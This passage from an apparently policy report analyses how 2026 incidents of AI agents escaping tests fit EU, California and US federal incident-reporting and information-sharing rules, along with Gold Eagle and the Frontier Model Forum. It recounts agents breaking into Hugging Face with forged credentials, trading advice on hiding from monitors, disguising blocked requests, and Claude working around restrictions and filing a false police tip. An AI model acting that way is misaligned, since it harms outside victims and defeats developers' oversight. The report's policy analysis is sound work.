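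Outside evaluators were quicker to share what they found. In a post on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two cases in which its models had gone beyond the limits of tests run by others:

| Evaluator | What happened | Evaluator told OpenAI | OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Models used real outside accounts and services during a simulated attack; the institute detected this on 28 July | 3 August | 4 August |
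| Irregular, a security company | A model attacked a real website whose address matched the test's fictional target | 29 July | 4 August |

No reporting law appears to have prompted either notice. The evaluators needed to keep working with OpenAI, and staying silent about a failed test would have damaged that relationship. The wiki's owners had no such relationship with the company.

### Anthropic's disclosures in July and October

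The Hugging Face attack seems to have led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the company reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A configuration error had connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July. No monitor had caught them at the time, which suggests that other developers could also find incidents by searching old logs.

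Anthropic made a second set of disclosures on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. These actions included the incomplete visa applications on the State Department's site. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

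In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The police tip and the posts on DSEwiki looked like spam to the people who received them. Someone who sees only one strange message has little reason to suspect that it came from an AI developer's test, let alone to report it to an AI regulator. A system that relies on victims' reports will therefore miss many cases like these, while the developer has the logs that would identify the sender.

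### Was either OpenAI case reportable in the EU?

The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about DSEwiki. Its spokesman would not give the date, so the report could have arrived weeks before the story broke or on the same weekend. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it is also unclear which obligation OpenAI was reporting under.

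A report can be filed even when the law doesn't require one, so the table compares each case with the four outcomes in the AI Act's definition.

| Outcome in the EU definition | DSEwiki | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Death or serious harm to health | None known | None known |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No, the site was a largely dormant wiki | Unlikely, since Hugging Face contained the attack |
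| (c) Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Unlikely | Possible, if the agents obtained personal data |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Weak, because a volunteer could delete the posts | Arguable, because agents copied private code and took over servers |

The Hugging Face attack arguably led to outcomes (c) or (d). When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it was still assessing whether customer or partner data had been affected. If the agents took personal data, the attack may have involved a breach of data-protection law, and (c) has no severity threshold. For (d), the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage are relevant under the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The damage looks temporary because Hugging Face could replace credentials and rebuild servers, but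 it could be argued that a company cannot undo the copying of its private code.

The DSEwiki posts do not clearly meet any of the four. Hennis (2026) raised the same doubt in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The posts took up tens of hours of a volunteer's time, a real burden but hardly serious harm to property. They matter mainly as an early warning, because they showed that agents could coordinate in secret and get around posting restrictions, at about the time other OpenAI agents were learning to do much the same inside the company.

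The other legal question is whether the Act's exclusion for testing before release applies. Küsters thinks it does, whereas Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face attack reportable, though similar ones may not be. Küsters adds that the reporting duty covers only providers of marketed models. The attack was carried out mainly by a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In his view the gap is structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent accident investigators also cover test flights.

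The strongest fact against Küsters is that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. Agents running on it broke into one of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI had changed the model's settings for the test, but it was already selling the model to the public, so an exemption for testing before release is hard to apply. OpenAI would have had a much better case for staying silent if only the research model had been involved, and a duty to report that depends on which model broke in is a poor basis for early warning.

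A Commission official has read the Act more broadly, arguing that it can apply when a model escapes a test environment and affects the EU market, according to a Euronews report summarised by Hardwareluxx. The Act's text partly supports this, because the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase fits a planned trial better than an accidental escape. It may fit the DSEwiki incident better than the Hugging Face one, because OpenAI deliberately let the wiki agents browse the live web. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the wiki agents ran on a released model.

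OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which also covers incidents before release, and this may matter more in practice than the exemption. It strengthens the case for reporting the Hugging Face attack, but the Code does not lower the threshold of harm, so it is still unclear whether the DSEwiki incident should be reported. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the Code or in guidance, how developers should report serious incidents in testing before release.

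### Was either case reportable in California?

Of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's SB 53, only deception of the developer is a plausible fit for either case.

| Kind of incident | DSEwiki | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury | No | No, nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | Probably not; it was a cyberattack without human oversight, but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
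| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No | No, although OpenAI had lost control of its agents |
| Deception of the developer that subverts its controls and materially raises catastrophic risk | Arguable on deception, weak on risk | Arguable |

It is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense that SB 53 requires. In the Hugging Face case, agents forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's own systems, which is deceptive in the ordinary sense. On DSEwiki, agents exchanged advice on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, and some disguised blocked web requests as permitted ones. OpenAI could answer that the agents were looking for any way past an obstacle and did not aim to mislead the company. The statute refers to deceptive techniques, so the answer may depend on whether a court considers the agents' methods or their motives.

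The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably does not apply. OpenAI designed the July test to measure hacking of assigned targets and did not ask the models to deceive it. The wiki agents were looking up facts on the web, which is even less like such an evaluation.

The two cases differ on the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and wrote that its models had become capable enough that real loss of control was possible. Those statements would be useful evidence for a regulator. Swapping answers on a wiki is much weaker evidence of a risk of mass casualties. If the Hugging Face attack qualified and the reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it. If OpenAI discovered the deception during the June alert or the July outage, the deadline was earlier.

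Others read the law more narrowly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events". Nolan also wrote that no US legislation requires OpenAI to disclose them. They are probably right about DSEwiki, but the rule on deception makes the Hugging Face case less certain than they suggest.

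The public does not know whether California received a report about either case. Governor Newsom's September order mentioned loss-of-control incidents that large developers had recently reported, but this could refer to the companies' public statements. If OpenAI did report to California, SB 53's secrecy rules would hide the fact. The public therefore has no way to tell whether California's system worked or failed in these cases.

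### Investigations and a lawsuit

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin. ABC Color reported that the Commission had confirmed formal requests to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September, so the requests officials described in October may not have been the first. The Commission had announced no breach or penalty by mid-October.

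US authorities used general investigative powers, which do not depend on whether an event was reportable under an AI law. By late August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026) reports that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

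The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It was looking for possible violations and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify* (October 2026).

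These investigations can force companies to produce records that they would not volunteer, but they began after the damage was done and the public had heard about it. They may also affect what companies disclose next time. OpenAI's technical report describes, almost hour by hour, what its staff saw, including the advice on 27 June that the test could continue. Other developers need this kind of detail to avoid the same mistake, but a plaintiff can use it to argue that the attack was foreseeable. Neither the EU's rules nor California's offers a safe harbour to a company that publishes it.

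## The US federal government: a sharing law, a clearinghouse and a task force

The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies a safe harbour for sharing some safety information, which EU and California rules don't offer. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act covers cyberattacks and software flaws but few other dangers from AI. No federal statute requires AI developers to report AI incidents as such, so agencies depend largely on what companies choose to tell them. In 2026 the White House added a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, and a task force that is working on national standards for incident reports.

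### What companies may share under the 2015 Act

The Act covers two kinds of information, according to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat or a security vulnerability, such as malware, a way around a security control, or the kinds of files an intruder stole. A "defensive measure", such as a firewall rule, detects or blocks a threat. The company's purpose in sharing the information must be to protect a computer system or the data on it.

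After the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face could have used the Act to share the internet addresses that the attack came from and the flaws that the agents exploited. The Act probably would not have covered complete copies of the 41 affected servers. According to the guidance, the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive would probably fall outside the Act, although indicators extracted from the drive would qualify.

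Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. When sharing a fraudulent email, it can keep the sender's address but usually has to remove the recipients' names. If attackers have hijacked one employee's account at a large company, the indicator can also include that employee's address, because other companies need it to block the attack. The duty covers only what the company knows when it shares the indicator, and the company can use software to check.

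This rule matters more for AI developers than for most companies, because their evidence is often conversations. If someone asks a chatbot for help with malware and mentions an illness in the same exchange, the developer could share the malware and the technique but would normally have to cut the medical detail. Under the guidance, user-written messages need particular care.

### What the Act protects companies from

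The protection depends on who receives the information.

| Recipient | Protection from lawsuits over the sharing | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| The channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through an automated feed, web form or email | Yes | Exemption from public-records laws, limits on regulatory use, and no loss of trade-secret protection or legal privilege |
| The company's own federal regulator | Yes | The same |
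| Any other federal agency | Only for follow-up messages about an indicator already shared by one of the two routes above | The same |
| Another company, or an ISAC | Yes | Exemption from federal antitrust law |

A bank can share information with its regulator, but an AI developer generally has no federal regulator of its own and would use DHS's channel. A company that tells another agency first does not get the protection from lawsuits, even if that agency immediately forwards the message to DHS.

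The protection from lawsuits covers only the act of sharing, so customers whose data an intruder stole can still sue over the theft. The law also bars federal, state and local governments from using a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activity or to bring an enforcement action over that activity. This offers little reassurance to a company that fears it has broken the law. Regulators may also draw on shared indicators when they write new cybersecurity rules.

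Sharing under the Act does not replace any report that another law requires. A developer that sends DHS an indicator must still report to California if the event is a critical safety incident.

DHS passes what it receives to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies. DHS also checks indicators that arrive through the automated feed and then sends them to everyone else on the feed, naming the source only if the source agrees. DHS shared 12 million indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). Those totals do not measure how many attacks the recipients stopped.

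The law firm Wiley Rein gives a more concrete example in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). It credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI contained the intruders in the United States and shared information with 80 other countries. Wiley Rein advises businesses that rely on the Act, and it is hard to know how much companies would have shared without it.

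### Which AI risks fall outside the Act

Congress wrote the Act for hackers and malware. Its definitions fit some AI risks well and exclude others altogether.

| What a developer learns | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent has broken into another company's servers | Yes | The agent's method and the flaw it used are indicators |
| A model has found a weakness in widely used software | Yes | The weakness is a security vulnerability |
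| Agents are filling a public wiki with unwanted posts | Arguable | The posts may damage the site's information, but the Act excludes acts that only break a consumer service's terms |
| A model has deceived its developer to avoid monitoring | Arguable | This fits if the monitoring protects a computer system |
| A model gives useful advice on making a pathogen | Probably not | The danger is to people, not to a computer system |
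| A model confuses micrograms with milligrams | No | The error does not help anyone defeat a security control |
| A recruitment tool rejects women unlawfully | No | The harm has nothing to do with computer security |

The Act may protect warnings about some jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) but not others, depending on whether the jailbreak defeats a security control. It defines this as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information. A jailbreak that makes an AI assistant reveal a customer's emails defeats such a control. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon fits the definition badly, because bypassing it doesn't harm the computer system or its data.

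Companies may still share information that the Act does not cover, but without its protections. One of these is the antitrust exemption, which matters when the companies are competitors. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a separate agreement to share information about some of these risks with each other.

### Two lapses and a December deadline

The Act was still in force on 6 December 2026. It will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

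| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original ten-year term ends and the Act lapses |
| Late 2025 | Congress revives it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The Act lapses again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs an extension to 30 September 2026, retroactive to the first expiry |
| 2 September 2026 | Trump signs a stopgap funding law that extends the Act to 11 December |

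The February law covered the earlier gaps retroactively, but company lawyers could not have counted on that while the Act was out of force. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours renewing the Act, reported in *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) that when the Act first lapsed, some companies said they would keep sharing and others would not commit to it.

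Another short extension is likely. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House has sent Congress its requests for a stopgap bill to fund the government until 31 March 2027. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reports that Representative Joe Courtney also expects funding to run into March. But extending the government's funding does not by itself extend the Act, so Congress would have to include an extension of the Act in the stopgap bill or pass one separately.

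The House passed a defence policy bill that includes a longer renewal of the Act, to 2035, and adds a definition of AI. The bill would also address AI used strictly for cybersecurity, but that provision would not help with dosing errors or advice on pathogens. The renewal has stalled, and in July the Senate failed to begin debate on its own version of the bill.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked renewal because he wants it to address free-speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

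### A council that closed, and its replacement

The 2015 Act protects the exchange of technical data. Companies also want to discuss their weaknesses in general terms with officials and each other, for example how long a region could manage if its water controllers failed. From 2006 they did this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which brought the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) together with the owners of water, power and telecommunications systems. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that protects civilian networks and runs the channel under the Act.

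CIPAC was exempt from the federal law that opens advisory committees' meetings and records to the public. DHS closed it in March 2025 as part of a wider closure of advisory councils. FDD reports that oil and gas companies then refused to give the government a cybersecurity working group's findings, and cancelled a spring meeting, because they no longer knew what they could safely share.

Fifteen months later, on 1 July 2026, DHS published a notice creating the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director (Rural Health Information Hub, *DHS*, 2026). ANCHOR-CI will run for two years unless the Secretary extends it (Edwards, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*,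 2026).

ANCHOR-CI lacks the legal protection that companies valued most in CIPAC. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes it as protection from liability, which let executives discuss incidents in groups without antitrust or regulatory exposure. FDD describes it more narrowly, as an exemption from public disclosure that also reduced the antitrust risk. In both accounts, companies spoke more freely as a result. At an ANCHOR-CI meeting, the 2015 Act would still protect a company that shared a malware sample, but not necessarily one that said it was generally unprepared.

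### How warnings reach states and towns

A federal agency that learns of an attack on water systems may not know whom to call in each of several thousand towns. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, has long collected warnings from federal agencies, security companies and its own members, and sent alerts to state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

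Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw in the software that controls water pumps. One town tells the centre about strange commands, and the next day a town in another state reports the same thing. Each town saw only a fault, but the centre can compare the two reports and recognise a campaign. It then warns its other members and tells CISA, which can alert utilities that are not members.

Federal money used to make the centre's core services free. CISA ended its funding agreement on 30 September 2025, the day the 2015 Act first lapsed, and the centre moved to paid membership. CISA instead offered grants and its own free services to state and local governments.

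The change weakens the downward route to small towns, where it was already weakest. A large state can afford the fee and has its own security staff, but a town with one IT worker may lack both the money and the staff. A town that leaves can still read CISA's public alerts, but it loses the centre's members-only warnings and someone to call at night. The centre also no longer gets information about attacks on that town.

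The 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims covers companies but not state and local governments. However, those governments' public-records laws do not apply to indicators that others share with them under the Act. Publicly owned water, gas and electric utilities count as private entities and get the full protection. That protection became more important in July 2026, after cyberattacks on water and wastewater systems in several states. According to Federal News Network, Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry group for the security of such systems, said that shared information lets CISA and the FBI warn other possible victims before attackers reach them.

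### Gold Eagle: from an AI's discovery to a patch

AI models that find software flaws quickly can help defenders but also produce more reports than people can check. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. Participation is voluntary and the order creates no duty to report, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

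Imagine that a security company's model finds that a program for controlling water pumps accepts commands without a password. The report would pass through five steps:

1. **Submission.** The company sends the finding to Gold Eagle. Researchers who find flaws by traditional means keep using CISA's existing system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE).
2. **Validation.** Gold Eagle checks whether the flaw is real. AI tools can write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist.
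3. **Removal of duplicates.** If two other companies' models found the same flaw that week, Gold Eagle identifies the overlap, so the vendor does not have to investigate it three times.
4. **Disclosure to the vendor.** A report that meets CISA's requirements opens a case in VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute provides. The vendor learns of the flaw there before the public does.
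5. **Patching.** The vendor writes a fix, and Gold Eagle helps to set priorities and get the fix to operators. It cannot order the vendor to write one or the utility to install it.

ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes the first four steps, which CISA and the Treasury put into software in August. Several agencies share the work:

| Organisation | Role |
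|---|---|
| Treasury | Formed the clearinghouse and helps manage it, with an early emphasis on banks |
| CISA | Processes reports and coordinates disclosure through VINCE |
| Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) | Helps manage the clearinghouse; the order also brings in the National Security Agency, which belongs to the department |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advised the Treasury on forming it |
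| AI developers, open-source groups and infrastructure companies | Share findings voluntarily |

At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how Gold Eagle would work with CISA's other programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The August software settled the last of these for VINCE. Data protection is the most serious of the three, because a collection of verified, unfixed flaws would be very valuable to an attacker.

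There is little evidence of results. On launch day, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to collect reports from several industries, coordinate checks and help deploy patches, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The White House gave no figures, and CISA launched the software for handling reports a month later. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to fix first.

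Setting priorities may well be Gold Eagle's most useful job. At a security conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" of the flaws that AI finds, Mondaq reported. A small utility that receives 200 patches in a month may install none of the important ones in time. The clearinghouse would help by telling the utility which five to install first, even if it never found a flaw itself.

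But Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in software, not harm that AI causes. It would not accept a report of an overdose, and companies must report an attack in progress through other channels. Its legal basis is also fragile. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the clearinghouse would be at risk without the 2015 Act's protections. If the Act expired, contracts between the government and participants might replace some of those protections, but a contract cannot override public-records or antitrust laws as a statute can.

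### The AI-ISAC that the White House promised

In July 2025 the White House's AI strategy called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Companies and agencies would use it to share reports of threats, vulnerabilities and incidents linked to AI systems. In February 2026 the plan was still what CISA official Andersen called "a pre-decisional memo", and he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had and to balance the roles of government and industry.

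The administration set up Gold Eagle in six weeks, so it can create such a body quickly when it wants to. Gold Eagle has since taken over the centre's intended work on vulnerabilities. It does not cover incident reports, which the developers involved in the summer's break-ins would have had most reason to send.

### The task force and a national reporting standard

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force on AI's security risks, which he called the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Later that month the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately.

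The task force met again on 12 November. Its vice chair, Emil Michael, who leads technology at the Defense Department, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how to get infrastructure companies to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. Four months earlier, DHS had set up ANCHOR-CI without the legal protection that would have reduced that fear.

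A task force cannot impose a duty that Congress has not created, even if the word "immediately" sounds stricter than the state deadlines. A federal standard could still bind companies that opted into it under California's SB 53. If that standard defined an incident in the 2015 Act's terms, it would cover the Hugging Face attack but not a case in which a model nearly helped someone make a pathogen.

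CISA has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA has the contacts with those operators and processes Gold Eagle's reports. If it has no part in writing the standard, the government could ask for information that CISA's systems cannot handle, or send reports to an office that cannot warn the operators.

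CISA is also preparing a mandatory reporting scheme. Under a 2022 law, infrastructure companies will have to report serious cyber incidents to it within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The agency missed the law's deadline of October 2025 and its own target of May 2026, and now plans to finish the rule in September 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026*. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the rule would require the power company, not the agent's developer, to report the intrusion. Like DSEwiki's moderator, the company might not know that an AI was behind it.

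### Hersman's proposal for a fusion center

The federal channels mainly handle unclassified information about computers. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) argues that the next serious warning may concern biology, where companies and the government have no established way of sharing information. Hersman formerly led the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction.

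Hersman uses an example from June 2026 to show what happens without such a channel. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two versions of a model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after someone found a jailbreak. Anthropic disputed the decision and called the jailbreak narrow. It restored access on 30 June, after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman writes that they had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went along.

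She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body where officials and company staff with security clearances would combine what they know. Information would move in both directions:

- **From government to companies:** intelligence about how hostile states and groups try to obtain weapons, so that developers can test models against real methods instead of imagined ones.
- **From companies to government:** prompt reports of suspicious use, with unnecessary details removed, so that analysts can connect attempts made on different companies' models.

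Suppose one developer sees a user ask how to grow a certain bacterium, and another sees questions about drying it into a powder. Each request might be innocent. An intelligence agency may know that a particular group is trying to do both. Today the agency may be unable to tell the developers what to look for, and the developers may not realise that the requests are connected.

Hersman wants the center to put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats first, and to leave ordinary cyber incidents to ISACs. She notes that several research groups have proposed similar channels. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies, but she considers the memorandum too focused on cybersecurity and too reliant on one-off arrangements.

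The argument for a classified channel is convincing where the threat itself is secret, because developers cannot test for a method that nobody may describe to them. But the channel would put users' privacy at risk, because companies would send reports about suspicious users to intelligence agencies, and these could include a student's badly worded question. Hersman calls for strong protection of civil liberties, which would have to include rules on how long the center keeps a report and what else the government may use it for. The center would also struggle to warn hospitals and towns, since few people there have security clearances. Someone would have to write an unclassified version of each warning, and no existing office has that job for biological risks from AI.

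### December 2026: weaknesses in cryptography

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had long gone unnoticed, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. In early December, companies and officials faced the problem of warning people about the weaknesses without explaining them.

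The companies told the US government first. On 2 December, US security agencies called for rapid upgrades to government and private systems, and Anthropic later said the announcement referred to its findings. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret communications and breaks those of other countries, said the discoveries posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. It urged those who own, operate or supply national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

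The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the NSA had also asked them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The NSA did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP's questions about this.

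On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They were also moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

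The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. They wrote that "[s]lowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026).

The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Their warning could still be useful because every user has the same remedy, which is to replace the threatened encryption. A bank can do that without knowing how the attack works. Many other AI hazards cannot be addressed without more detail. A hospital, for example, cannot protect patients from the dosing error unless it knows which tool makes it.

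Attackers can learn from even a vague warning that a search will succeed. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites Axios on the dilemma of how to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the companies' account. Without the dates, they can't tell how prompt the report to the government was, or how long officials waited before warning everyone else. "No immediate threat" and "significant threat" can both be true if an attack is not yet practical but replacing the encryption will take years. But the public has to rely for that assessment on two companies with commercial interests and an agency that has its own uses for broken encryption.

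The 2015 Act seems to cover the report, since a weakness in encryption is a security vulnerability. But if the companies sent it directly to the NSA instead of through DHS's channel, the report would be exempt from public-records laws while the companies would not be protected from lawsuits.

The case for a pause is that each new discovery is another secret that someone could steal or leak, while most organisations have barely started to replace their encryption. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagreed in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She accepts that researchers should disclose such findings carefully, but opposes slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

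Her point is hard to rebut because two companies had already found weaknesses independently within months of each other. A pause by both would not stop foreign laboratories, or criminals who later obtain a capable model. It would also delay the search for weaknesses in the new encryption, which defenders need to find before the whole internet depends on it. The NSA's other reported request, to keep the work within a small team, is easier to defend because it would reduce the risk of leaks without stopping the research. However, it would also exclude academic cryptographers, who are best able to check the new encryption.

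## The Frontier Model Forum: information sharing between competing developers

Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, yet they published their December warning about cryptography together. In March 2025, they and the other members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI.

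Sharing safety information was part of the Forum's mandate from its launch in 2023. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed. It also tried a simpler kind of exchange, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

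### What members share

The agreement covers three categories. The cases in the last column are invented.

| Category | Forum's examples | Plausible case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) | A tester finds that splitting a forbidden request across three languages defeats several companies' safeguards |
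| Threats of unauthorised access to models, or manipulation of them | Possible attackers, methods of attack, technical traces | A developer catches a criminal group using stolen passwords to look for model weights, and shares the internet addresses it used |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy | A test shows that an unreleased model can escape a test environment that other developers also use |

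The Forum limits information sharing to major risks to national security and public safety. A flaw that makes a model confuse micrograms with milligrams would probably fall outside the agreement, even though every member's model might have it.

### Who receives a warning, and what they may do with it

The Frontier Model Forum restricted sharing to its members when the agreement began, and in May 2026 it still described the arrangement as a pilot among the six companies. In its published accounts, the Forum does not say whether every member receives every submission or whether its staff analyse submissions first.

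Recipients may use the information only for nine purposes, all tied to safety and security:

- detecting threats;
- making models safer during development;
- planning responses to incidents;
- evaluating models;
- strengthening safeguards;
- safety research;
- writing internal safety policies;
- monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access;
- finding weaknesses in their own systems.

Suppose one member shares prompts that get models to explain how to grow a pathogen. A competitor is allowed to train its own model to refuse them, add them to its tests, or watch for customers who try them, but not to use them to make a product more capable. The Forum's brief mentions no penalty for breaking these limits and no outside body that checks compliance.

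Governments do not automatically see what members share. In May 2026 the Forum was still planning to explore sharing with government partners, and the nine permitted uses of shared information do not include passing it to a regulator. Members can brief officials about their own findings, and a private agreement cannot cancel their duties under EU or state law. But it is unclear whether a company that learns of a danger from a competitor may tell the authorities.

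### Results so far

Members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update. The Forum used some of this material to develop guidance on how models should answer "dual-use" prompts, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes, in biology and cybersecurity. It also built datasets for testing models' answers, and said it would share more about these resources later in the year.

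In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of submissions, identifies a flaw that a member fixed, or states how quickly a warning reached the other members. NASA, by contrast, publishes monthly counts of aviation reports.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, noticed the lack of detail early. In November 2025 it compared companies' practices and found that "details on implementation and use are unclear". It also found no public evidence that Elon Musk's company xAI, which is not a Forum member, systematically shared incident data with others in the industry. Since then the Forum has disclosed more about the agreement's rules than about its results.

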